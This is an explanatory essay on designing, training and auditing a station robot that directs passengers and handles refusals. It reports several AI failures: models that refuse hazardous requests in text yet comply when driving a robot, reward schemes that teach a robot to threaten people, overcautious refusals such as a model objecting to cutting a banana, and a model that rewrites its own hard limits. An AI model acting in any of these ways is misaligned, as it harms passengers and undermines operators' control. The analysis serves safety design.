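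The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. He blamed the trouble on how Waymo managed its operations, not on a software failure in the cars. At a city hearing described by SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, Waymo acknowledged that the surge also delayed answers on the hotline that firefighters and police use to reach the company.

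A station could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one member of staff needs 30 seconds to deal with a handover, and five robots each hand over one refusal a minute during a serious delay. She can answer only two of the five calls each minute, so after ten minutes 30 calls are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes. The calls are likely to pile up when the stairs are most dangerous. The robots should combine routine refusals into a single message, such as "One passenger in three is ignoring the closure", and keep separate calls for people who need help.

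If nobody answers its call, the robot should stop pressing the person, because it has already given its reasons and any further step would need a human's decision. The stairs remain closed, so the robot keeps the closure notice up, warns the next passenger and goes on calling. It also has to wait somewhere out of people's way. Waymo's waiting cars blocked the road even though each had followed a cautious rule, and a robot that stopped at the top of the stairs would leave less room for people coming up.

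### When to press again

The state machine sets the most that a robot may say to anyone. Often it should say less, and a weighing rule can help to decide. The robot should press again only if

*q* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

Here *q* is the chance that the person should comply, and *d* is how much another attempt would raise the chance that they do. *H* is the harm that compliance would avoid, and *C* is the downside of trying again, including the annoyance to the person and everyone in earshot.

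Suppose a gap in a queue does 1 unit of harm. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the woman in front of the gap is in the queue, and another reminder would make her 30 percentage points more likely to move up. The expected benefit of the reminder is 0.6 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.18. If the reminder itself does 0.5 units of harm, the robot should stop reminding her.

*H* is much larger on the staircase, but it should include only the harm that this one passenger would add. In the earlier example, each extra person on the stairs adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury. If the station counts an injury as 100,000 times worse than a gap in a queue, *H* is 100. If the robot is also 90% sure of its direction and an explanation would raise the chance of compliance by 20 percentage points, the benefit of explaining is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18. That is far more than 0.5, so the robot should explain.

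For small harms, the rule stops the robot without a cap on repetitions. Suppose someone is standing in a narrow walkway and *H* is 3. With *q* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.3, the first repetition is worth 0.81, and the robot should try it. If the person stays put, the robot has to lower *q*, because people warned by mistake make up a growing share of those who don't respond, and *d*, because someone who has ignored two requests will probably ignore a third. With *q* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.15, another attempt is worth 0.36, and the robot should give up.

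The rule also needs a correction for people who comply with a wrong direction. If *W* is the harm done when someone obeys and shouldn't have, the robot should press only if

*q* × *d* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *W*.

*W* is perhaps 1 for a commuter sent on a needless detour, which makes almost no difference, but for the doctor it can decide whether the robot should give way. Suppose that after she speaks, the robot puts the chance that she is needed below at 50%, and that turning her back if she is needed would do 500 units of harm. With *d* at 0.2, pressing her would have an expected benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 50.5, so the robot should let her go even though it can't tell whether she is a doctor.

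### What a large enough harm would permit

The same arithmetic can justify a robot doing much more than explaining. Suppose that when it rolls into people's paths, nine in ten turn back and, as in the earlier example, one in 200 falls. If a fall counts as an injury, *C* is 100,000 ÷ 200 = 500. The benefit is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, so the rule forbids blocking people this way. But if one more passenger added a 1 in 100 chance of an injury, *H* would be 1,000 and the benefit 810, and the robot would have to block people at the top of a staircase under the rule.

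The rule permits any action, however large *C* is, once *H* is greater than *C* ÷ (*q* × *d*), as long as *q* and *d* are above zero. If *H* has no upper limit, the rule can't exclude any action that meets this condition on *q* and *d*.

*H* is also the number the robot is least able to estimate. It can measure how often people turn back, but serious crushes are rare, so it will have almost no record of how much danger one more passenger adds. If a programmer mistakenly entered the harm of an injury (100,000) instead of the harm added by one passenger, the calculated benefit of blocking someone would rise from 81 to 81,000, and the robot would be most forceful when its numbers were most wrong. A hard limit prevents this by ruling out an action before the robot weighs anything. It also protects passengers from harms that a station has no right to trade against its own aims.

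### Two limits in words and in logic

Engineers can write such limits in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check whether household robots behave safely. The basic statements, such as "the oven is on", are true or false at each moment. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then". G means "always", F means "eventually", and *p* U *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true.

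The first limit is that the robot never drives into the path of a person who is within two metres of the top step. Let *edge* be true when somebody is that close to the step, and *block* be true when the robot is driving into that person's path. Then:

G(*edge* → ¬*block*)

Under this rule, the robot must never move into the way of anyone near a platform edge. It may still stand in front of someone who is well back from the edge.

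The second limit is that the robot never sends the police a recording of someone who refused until a member of staff has reviewed the case. An obvious way to write it is ¬*send* U *review*, which matches the "avoid until" template in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). But U also requires that the review happens at some point. If staff never got round to it, the robot would have broken the rule without sending anything. *SafeManip* (2026), a set of safety tests for robot arms, avoids this with a weaker "until":

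(¬*send* U *review*) ∨ G ¬*send*

The robot either sends nothing until the review or never sends anything. The station also needs a separate copy of this formula for each case, because with a single copy, one review on Monday morning would allow the robot to send every recording it made for the rest of the week.

"Eventually" causes trouble in handovers. A rule that every call must eventually get an answer is useless to a waiting passenger, because however long the silence has lasted, the answer could still come. *SafeManip* gives each such duty an explicit time limit. For the steward robot, with *timeout* becoming true ten seconds after a call, the duty would be:

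G(*call* → (¬*timeout* U (*answer* ∨ *stand_down*)))

After every call, either staff answer or the robot stands down before the time runs out.

People easily get such formulas wrong. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) compiled 22 reusable templates from 245 robot instructions in the research literature, then tried them on 441 other instructions, most of which were ambiguous. "Visit the kitchen and the office", for example, doesn't say whether the order matters. The paper also shows how an expert who wants the kitchen first can write a plausible formula that lets the robot visit the office first. Language models make mistakes too. When Zhan and colleagues had models translate household safety rules into logic, 71% of GPT-5.5's formulas and 76% of Claude Opus 4.7's were equivalent to the correct ones. Newer models may do better, but a station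 has so few hard limits that a person can check every formula by hand.

A correct formula still needs a way to control the robot's actions. One option is a shield, a separate program that checks each action the main software proposes and blocks or changes any that would break a limit. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a shield guarantees only the limit as someone encoded it, and only for what the system can detect. If the robot's map puts the top step half a metre from its actual position, the shield will enforce the limit in the wrong place.

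The shield should be separate because language models don't reliably keep to their own limits when they control a machine. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that six models refused 72% of a set of hazardous requests in text, but refused in only 18% of 612 trials when they controlled a physical robot. Of these, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text, but none in their 201 trials on the robot. A station can't assume that a model won't block passengers just because it talks sensibly about not blocking them.

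### Whether a score could do the same job

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that giving each consideration a suitable weight can't replace separate limits. He proposes a "Right-to-Act" check, in which a system may act only if it meets every required condition. If any condition fails, the system defers, asks for information or passes the decision on. These are much the same options as standing down, explaining and handing over.

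Lavi's proof compares this check with a system that adds up weighted signals and acts when the total reaches a threshold. If one required condition fails but the other signals are strong enough to reach the threshold, the scoring system allows an action that the check forbids, so the two systems aren't equivalent. His example is an online platform that suspends an account because its risk score is high, although nobody has verified the context.

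On the staircase, the robot might use a score to decide whether to press again, with a threshold of 0.8. The score could add 0.5 if the landing is full, 0.4 if the person is still walking and 0.1 if the person could hear the message. If the landing is full, someone who is still walking but couldn't have heard the robot would score 0.9, and the robot would treat them as refusing. Under Lavi's check, the robot would have to make itself heard first.

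But the proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold by themselves. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.95, they can't, and all three conditions must be met. Lavi accepts that weights can work this way, but says that the designer has then turned the score into a set of hard constraints. So his theorem shows only that a weighted score can fail to enforce a required condition.

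Nayebi's system adds up five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer to people. This works only because the value of the task has a maximum, which Nayebi calls *B*. If the system has to learn the scores from data, the guarantee weakens to an upper bound on the probability of failure.

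The steward robot's weighing rule could copy this. If the station capped *H* at 1,000 and set the penalty for driving into someone's path near the top step at 2,000, the rule could never permit that move, because *q* and *d* can't exceed 1. But after an accident, somebody might raise the cap to 5,000 to make the robot explain itself more persistently, and unintentionally remove the limit on blocking. A limit kept separate from the weighing rule would still apply after that change.

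Designers can also give safety too much priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences in which any chance of one terrible outcome outweighs every ordinary benefit. It shows that no single number can represent such preferences, so the system has to compare safety first and consider anything else only to break a tie. If a station gave this kind of priority to preventing injuries on the stairs, the robot would never reopen them, because even one careful passenger might trip. It is safer to give absolute priority to rules about the robot's own actions, because the robot can always obey a ban on driving into people's paths but can't guarantee that nobody falls.

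### Emergencies nobody foresaw

The main objection to hard limits is that the people who write them can't foresee everything. Slavkovik and colleagues call a machine simple but "not very robust" if it always refuses whatever is on a fixed list. For example, a two-year-old might run towards the top step while her parents are looking at the departure board. The steward robot, a metre away, could stop her by rolling into her path, but the first limit forbids this. The robot can only shout, flash its light and call staff, and the child may fall.

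The objection is right that the limit gives the wrong result here, since any decent human steward would step in front of the child. But an exception for emergencies would not solve the problem. If the robot may drop the limit whenever it calculates that the danger is grave enough, it is weighing *H* again and can make the same errors that the limit was meant to contain. Staff could not approve an exception in the second or so before the child reaches the step.

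The station can still change the limit between shifts. If trials show that the robot reliably tells small children from adults and can stop a child without knocking her over, the manager can add an exception for small children. Until then, a gate or a person at the top of the stairs would protect children better than a looser rule. The second limit is less of a problem in an emergency, because a member of staff can review a recording in a minute or two.

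A robot needs a safe state to fall back on in situations that no rule covers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes ranking "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" above all other instructions. But according to the paper, such rankings are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, and they then depend on surrounding systems that can bring the machine to a safe state. What counts as safe depends on where the robot is, and stopping can be the wrong choice.

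### Whose word overrides the robot's

In June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, where officers were using flash-bang explosives on the window of a house. They ordered the robot to turn around, according to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026), and a company technician eventually took it away. Moritz writes in *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene* that the robot ignored repeated commands to leave the perimeter. DoorDash said the robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely.

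If the definition used for people applied to robots, Dot probably didn't refuse the orders, since there is no sign that it understood them. Its designers had given it a cautious default that was wrong inside a police cordon, where the officers needed it to leave. The officers also seem to have had no quick way to make it leave. Moritz thinks they could lawfully have disabled it but may not have known how to do so safely.

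California has since given its officials a more direct way to deal with driverless cars. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare an area closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The emergency provisions have applied since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They don't cover Arizona or robots in stations, but a station could set up a similar fast, verified channel. Two minutes would be too slow for a robot blocking a stretcher, so the robot must also respond to people on the spot.

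A robot can't easily tell a fire officer from someone in a similar jacket. It can avoid much of this problem by requiring less proof of authority for instructions that make it do less.

| Who gives the instruction | What they can make the robot do | What proof it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Move out of their way, stop talking to them or stop altogether | None |
| Station staff | Close or reopen the stairs, or let a particular person through | A staff card or a call from the control room |
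| Police or fire officers in an emergency | Leave the area at once | None on the spot, but the robot tells the control room |
| Police or fire officers in an emergency | Give passengers new directions | Confirmation from the control room |

If staff and emergency crews disagree, the robot should follow the emergency crews and tell the control room, which can send a person to take the robot's place. Nobody listed in the table can lift a hard limit on the spot. Police officers who want someone kept off the stairs by force can do it themselves, with the legal powers and responsibility of their job.

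A prankster could abuse the first row by telling the robot to stop, which would leave the stairs unattended. The station can limit the damage by having the robot alert the control room whenever anyone stops it, and by putting the closure notice on a separate sign that stays up when the robot is off.

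## How a robot could be trained and tested before it is used

A deference policy can require the steward robot to move aside for someone with an urgent reason, but it can't list every way a passenger might express that reason. The robot also has to judge whether people heard it and choose words they will understand. Programmers usually use machine learning to give robots these abilities, so the station has to know what behavior was rewarded in training and then check how the robot behaves.

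### Why rewarding compliance teaches pressure

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn more points, called reward. An obvious reward for the steward robot is one point for each passenger who turns back, because that is the station's goal and a camera can count them.

Suppose a hundred passengers walk up to the closed stairs. Ninety should turn back, and ten have a good reason to go down, like the doctor on her way to a patient. The robot can either explain that the landing is full or threaten to report people to the police.

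| What the robot does | Turn back and should | Turn back but shouldn't | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | 66 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 68 |
| Threatens | 67 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 75 |

Training would make the robot threaten people more often, even though six of the seven extra points come from people who should have gone down. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the program only has to try a threat occasionally and repeat whatever earns more points.

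A better reward would give a point for each person who rightly turns back and take one away for each who wrongly does. Explaining would then earn 64 points and threatening 59. But reviewers would have to work out who was right to turn back, and a doctor who leaves without a word looks like any other passenger on camera. If reviewers spot only half of the people who wrongly turned back and count the rest as successes, threatening again scores higher, with 67 points to 66.

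Real threats may not win more compliance. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* describes an online study in which 61 people imagined putting luggage into station lockers while a cleaning robot tried to get past. When the robot thanked them or apologised, about 86% said they would move. When it got louder so that bystanders noticed, 41% said so, and the other harsh approaches, including a threat to call security, did about as badly. A robot trained on these answers would probably have learned to apologise.

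That is reassuring, but only about 20 people judged each approach, and nobody had to move. Participants were also more likely to give in to a harsh approach if they felt the robot had power over them, so a threat might work better for a large robot in a police cap. In the station scene, how readily people would comply did not correlate significantly with how acceptable they found the robot's behaviour. A robot rewarded only for compliance could therefore keep scoring higher while passengers came to resent it.

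### Penalties and fixed constraints

The simplest remedy is to deduct points for pressure. In the invented example, deducting a tenth of a point for each threat would cut the threatening robot's total from 75 to 65, below the 68 for explaining. But the same deduction would be too small on a staircase where threats led by 15 points. A deduction also affects only the kinds of pressure that someone measures. If the robot loses points for mentioning the police, it may learn to raise its voice or stand closer instead.

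Engineers can make the penalty adjust itself. The program then maximises

*R* − λ(*V* − *d*),

where *R* is the average reward, *V* is the average number of violations, *d* is the number the designer will tolerate and λ is the price of a violation. The price rises during training for as long as *V* is above *d*. This removes the need to guess the right deduction, but it limits only an average. If *d* is one threat per 100 passengers, a robot that threatens one person in 100 is within its budget. That may be acceptable for needless repetitions, but not for driving into someone's path at the top of the stairs.

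Action masking is a fixed constraint that prevents the program from choosing a forbidden action, so the program never learns whether that action would have brought a higher reward. A shield can enforce the same limit after training. With either method, the robot can still do harm if it doesn't recognise a situation in which an action is forbidden.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) compared these methods in a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. A simulated person gives the robot a series of orders, some of them dangerous, and the robot has only a rough estimate of the risk. It can obey, ask a question, propose something else or refuse. A refusal can be plain or include a reason, and the reason can come with some sympathy or a safer alternative. The reward gives most weight to avoiding harm, less to finishing the task and least to social effects such as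 trust.

The researchers trained four versions of the robot with the same basic learning algorithm. They tested each version on the four types of simulated people it had trained with, then on three new types under harder conditions, such as noisier estimates of risk.

| Version of the robot | Harm, familiar people | Harm, new people | Trust, new people (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | 1.7% | 9.9% | 0.46 |
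| With a memory of earlier events | 1.9% | 11.4% | 0.56 |
| With an action mask | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.58 |
| With a self-adjusting penalty | 1.5% | 8.9% | 0.46 |

"Harm" here is the percentage of dangerous orders that the robot obeyed and that then caused harm. It leaves out orders that the robot obeyed without causing harm, so the robots obeyed dangerous orders more often than the percentages suggest. For example, a robot that obeyed every order scored only 70.2%.

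The mask did best, but only slightly. Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their summary that masking "eliminates unsafe compliance", but these figures show that some harm remained. The robot's poor estimates of risk may explain this, since a mask can't stop it from obeying an order it wrongly judges to be safe. All four versions did several times as much harm with new people as before, so who the robot trains with seems to matter more than whether it uses a mask or a penalty.

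Training did lead to much less harm than a simple written rule. In a separate comparison, a robot that refused whenever its estimate of the risk passed a fixed threshold had a harm rate of 25.8%, against 0.5% for a trained robot. But the trained robot's safety came partly from refusing too much. It refused almost twice as often, and 78% of its refusals were justified, compared with 91% for the rule-based robot.

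When the researchers removed the robot's options to ask questions and propose alternatives, harm with familiar people rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the robot became much worse at telling which orders to refuse. This supports letting the steward robot ask questions such as "Do you need help getting down?" as well as make statements.

### Simulated people who have reasons to refuse

Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to judge a robot's responses to risky requests. In one scene, a supervisor asks the robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with sympathy and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative. Every request was clearly dangerous, so the ratings don't show how people feel about a robot that refuses without good cause.

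In its current form, this benchmark can't test the steward robot, because people give the orders and the robot may refuse them. In a version for the station, the robot would give the direction. The simulated passenger might or might not hear it, and would then comply or refuse for a reason the robot couldn't see. The robot would choose from the options in its deference policy, such as explaining, moving aside and calling staff. The test would also have to account for harm to the people affected by a wrong decision, such as those on the landing or the doctor's patient.

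The simulation would also need to include language. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of how robots choose between acting, asking and refusing, notes that the disobedience benchmark uses only numbers. A robot trained only on numbers could learn when to explain, but it could not learn that a father who says "she was right behind me" is looking for a child.

Kuzmenko and Shvai describe their simulated people by traits such as impatience and tolerance of risk. Passengers on the stairs differ mainly in their reasons, so the designers should give each simulated passenger a reason for refusing and save some reasons for testing. They could train the robot on doctors, lost children and people who dislike taking orders from machines, then test it on someone who has seen smoke near the other staircase. The robot isn't ready for use if it can handle only the reasons it was trained on.

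A simulation can't settle whether threats work, though, because its designers decide how the simulated passengers react to them. A robot rewarded for passengers' compliance will learn to threaten them only if the designers assume that threats turn people back. The station should therefore forbid threats with a fixed constraint, regardless of the simulation's results.

### Written principles for robots that use language models

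An operator can also give written rules to a robot that runs on a language model. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution. The operator puts it at the start of the text the model receives, and the model checks whether a proposed action would break the rules.

The researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had models write most of the rules. A model started with a photograph of an ordinary room and suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table. An image generator made the new picture, and the model wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule reads, "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Another program then merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists.

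To test the constitutions, the researchers asked a model whether various instructions were undesirable and compared its answers with people's. On this test, called ASIMOV, the model agreed with people 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% with the best one. When the researchers told the model to treat good as bad but still obey any constitution, agreement was 33.6% without a constitution and 80.9% with the best one. Detailed rules therefore seem most useful as protection when someone has tampered with the model.

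The best constitution was almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. That is a lot for a robot to process while a passenger is walking towards the stairs, but a constitution of about 12,500 characters did nearly as well.

Several of the rules would suit the steward robot, such as speaking politely, not assuming what people intend and asking human supervisors about unfamiliar situations. Others fit badly. One requires the robot to obtain consent before any action, but a steward robot has to speak to people who never agreed to it. Another requires it always to put human safety first, which a model could interpret as permission to block anyone on a dangerous staircase.

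The method for improving the rules is a bigger problem. A model invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule to allow for it, and repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model changed it to allow for minimising harm. If the station applied this method to the rule against driving into anyone's path near the top step, the model would soon add an exception for emergencies, and the rule would no longer be a hard limit. The station can let a model suggest amendments about wording and tone, but it should not let the model amend the hard limits.

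Models also misread rules. In a live demonstration, one objected to cutting a banana because its constitution had a rule about being careful with fragile things. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review every constitution, and that their own are meant for research, not for use on working robots.

### What the newer tests measure

An ASIMOV score shows whether a model can judge an action, but a robot using that model may still act badly. A second version of the test, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), goes a little further. Models watched generated videos of accidents, based on hospital injury reports, and had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A passenger at walking pace covers about a metre in that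 time, half the width of the zone in which the steward robot must never block anyone.

The models also broke written limits on what a robot's body could safely do in at least 38.6% of cases. After further training to reason about such limits before answering, the models did better than any leading model of the time. This suggests that training a model on the station's rules may work better than just showing it the rules.

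Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 with a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the test as measuring whether the model that plans a robot's actions refuses unsafe ones and asks for human help when it is unsure. Asking for help in this way is similar to the handover in the steward robot's policy.

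*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planning model stops a humanoid when a person comes near and restarts it only once the area is clear. This makes sense for a robot moving boxes, but a steward robot that stopped whenever someone approached couldn't get out of the doctor's way. The station would therefore have to test stopping and moving aside together.

The station might not be allowed to use this model. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits its use in safety-critical work, such as transportation. That seems to include keeping people off a dangerous staircase in a station.

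*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The test also can't show how passengers respond to a robot's directions. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of everyday social behaviour, is more relevant because it covers when a robot should step in unasked and whether it changes course after a correction. But in its examples, the person correcting the robot is someone it serves, unlike a passenger who refuses a direction.

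### Why an ordinary trial says little

Watching the robot in the station for a week or two may not produce enough refusals to test it. The queue robot in Japan worked for ten days and met only two refusals, or apparent refusals, that staff had to resolve. Handling both well would have been very weak evidence that it was reliable, since a robot that mishandles half of all refusals still has a one in four chance of getting two right.

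A short calculation shows how many refusals would be enough. If the robot mishandles a share *p* of refusals, the chance that it makes no mistake in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that could still plausibly produce a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody has seen yet, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. To show with 95% confidence that the robot mishandles fewer than 1% of refusals, the station needs about 300 refusals without a mistake. At the rate of the queue trial, that would take 1,500 days. If the robot makes one mistake, the station needs about 470 refusals.

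The station would also need 300 refusals from each group of people it wants to be sure about. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that researchers can use the rule for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If one refusal in 50 comes from a wheelchair user, the station would need about 15,000 refusals to get 300 from wheelchair users.

Perfect scores on small tests deserve the same caution. Sermanet and colleagues report that a second model with a constitution caught all seven dangerous commands in a set from a driving test. A checker that misses a third of dangerous commands on average would still have about a 6% chance of catching all seven.

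A closed staircase would produce refusals much faster than a queue of families. If passengers behaved like the people at the Sydney exit, 300 refusals would take between 750 and 1,400 passengers, perhaps in a single rush hour. But most of those refusing would be commuters in a hurry, and the station might take years to collect 300 refusals from doctors. The station would also be learning from its mistakes while people were in danger.

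A test with no recorded failures means little if nobody could have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they trust a finding of none. If a robot is tested directing people away from a staircase, for example, someone has to look for cases like a doctor who needed to get through but turned back without objecting.

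### Actors, simulation and silent running

The station can get its 300 refusals sooner by staging them. At night, when the stairs are empty, actors can play the doctor, the father, the man who objects to taking orders from a machine, and a woman on crutches who can't reach the other staircase. If each scene takes two minutes, 300 take ten hours. Actors also let the station test emergencies without putting a patient or a child at risk.

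Actors know that nobody is in danger, and they may speak more clearly than a frightened parent. If one actor repeats the same scene 300 times, the tests aren't independent, so the rule of three doesn't apply. The station should therefore use many actors, vary the noise and crowding, and have people outside the design team write the scenes. It should also keep some scenes secret until the final test so the developers can't tune the robot to them.

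Drawing on 42 years of combined experience, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that robots be tested repeatedly, both in the laboratory and on site. For example, a robot may work perfectly on a smooth floor but badly on cobbles. They also warn that preparation cannot cover everything that happens in public, which is a reason to keep staff close by even after a robot has tested well.

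Simulation is cheaper still. A million simulated refusals without a mistake would give an upper bound of 0.0003% on the mistake rate, but only for simulated passengers. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's tests, harm rose from under 2% to between 8% and 11% when the people changed, and real passengers will probably differ from simulated ones more than those groups differed from each other. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on an earlier Google model, describes work on programs that automatically search for situations where the robot goes wrong. The staff can then stage the worst of these with actors.

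In silent running, the robot stands near a human steward and records what it would have done, but says nothing. If the steward deals with 400 people in a day and the robot would have done the same for 380 of them, reviewers can compare the two choices in the other 20 cases without knowing which was the robot's. They should also check some of the 380, because the steward and the robot may both have been wrong.

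This is a good way to find false admonishments, since reviewers only need to check whether the person was doing anything wrong. It works poorly for studying what happens after a refusal, because the passengers are responding to a human steward, and many who obey her might have walked past the robot. Once the robot's choice differs from the steward's, nobody can know what the passenger would have done next.

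The station can make up for some of these weaknesses by using the methods in order: simulation to find likely failures, actors to test the robot's responses to them, and silent running to check its judgement of real crowds. The robot can then start speaking to passengers, at first with a member of staff confirming each admonishment, as the operator of the queue robot did.

### An audit for the steward robot

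An audit needs a list of situations with an agreed right response to each. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for robots that respond to hazards, is a useful model because it scores asking for clarification, refusing, recovering from an error and calling a human as different responses. *CATWAY* mentions another recent test that counts asking and refusing as the same outcome. If the station similarly counted every encounter that ended quietly as a success, it couldn't tell a robot that called staff for the father from one that just stopped talking to him.

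The list should include people who refuse, people who only seem to refuse, and people who are already doing what the robot asks. It should also include several robots calling the same staff member at once. If 300 tests are spread evenly over ten situations, each situation gets only 30, so the robot could still mishandle as many as one in ten cases of any one kind. The station should run more tests of the situations in which a mistake could kill someone.

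These are possible measures, with thresholds that a station would have to adapt and defend:

| Measure | What to count | Result that should stop the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Times it drives into someone's path near the top step, or sends a recording without review | One |
| False admonishments | Share of admonished people who had done nothing wrong | More than 5% |
| Attempts after a clear no | Anything beyond one explanation | One case in the staged tests, or a repeated pattern in service |
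| Urgent reasons | People with an emergency whom it delays or turns back | One case in the staged tests |
| Time to handover | Seconds until a person answers | More than one call in 20 unanswered after ten seconds |
| Differences between groups | Each measure above, for each group | A gap that chance can't easily explain |

The queue robot's detector would have failed on false admonishments without its operator.

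Testers need data on many passengers to tell whether the robot treats groups differently. If it wrongly admonishes 4 of 100 younger passengers and 8 of 100 older ones, chance alone could easily explain the gap. If the counts were 40 and 80 in groups of 1,000, chance almost certainly couldn't explain it. The robot shouldn't guess passengers' ethnicity or disabilities from video for these comparisons, because the guesses would be unreliable and intrusive. Volunteers in the staged tests can give this information themselves.

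For each encounter, the log should record the software version, the direction the robot gave, what its cameras showed on the landing, any reply it heard, each change of state and when staff answered. A clean record applies only to the software version in use at the time, so the station should repeat the simulations and staged tests after an update.

The maker and the station both want the robot to pass, so neither should examine it alone. An outside laboratory could run the staged tests, and the public body that oversees the station could review random samples of the logs, though it should draw the samples itself. The body should also publish the stopping rules before the first test, because once a station has paid for ten robots and sent its stewards elsewhere, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

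### What existing standards and proposals require

Technical standards for robots deal mainly with physical danger. Jindal and colleagues say that ISO 10218-1, an industrial robot standard revised in 2025, covers broad physical hazards, and that ISO/TS 15066 gives early guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. These limits matter on a staircase, but a robot could meet them all and still spend ten minutes scolding a passenger who has done nothing wrong.

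For police robots, the Policing Project wants a government agency or standards organisation to set minimum levels of physical safety for robots near the public, with independent tests. It would also require sellers to support their marketing claims with data. To show why this is needed, Isaacs and colleagues cite the security robot company Knightscope, which claimed that its robots had cut crime reports in one Californian city by 46%. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

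| What the audit needs | What the proposals ask for |
|---|---|
| Tests before use | Independent tests of physical safety (Policing Project) |
| Measures of how the robot treats people | A report on each deployment, including any enforcement action (Policing Project); public data on whether robots achieve their goals (Isaacs and colleagues) |
| Differences between groups | Advance notice of where patrol robots will go and why (Policing Project) |
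| Logs | An automatic record of operators' commands (Policing Project); possibly video of whole deployments, deleted after a set time (Isaacs and colleagues) |
| Outside examiners | Routine audits by public officials (Policing Project) |
| A way to stop the robot | Sellers who can disable robots that police use unlawfully (Policing Project) |

The advance notice would help reveal whether police send robots mainly to certain neighbourhoods, but not whether a robot treats two people on the same staircase differently. Isaacs and colleagues also want public web pages with figures on what each robot does. They cite Chula Vista, California, where police publish the number and types of calls their drones answer and the average response time. A station could likewise publish figures on refusals, false admonishments and handover times.

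The Policing Project's accountability proposals don't include measures of false admonishments, attempts after a clear refusal, or the time before a handover. They assume a human operator decides how the robot deals with people, so there is less need to measure the robot's own persistence. A station whose robot speaks for itself would have to write these measures into its contract with the maker, along with the right to switch the robot off when it fails them.
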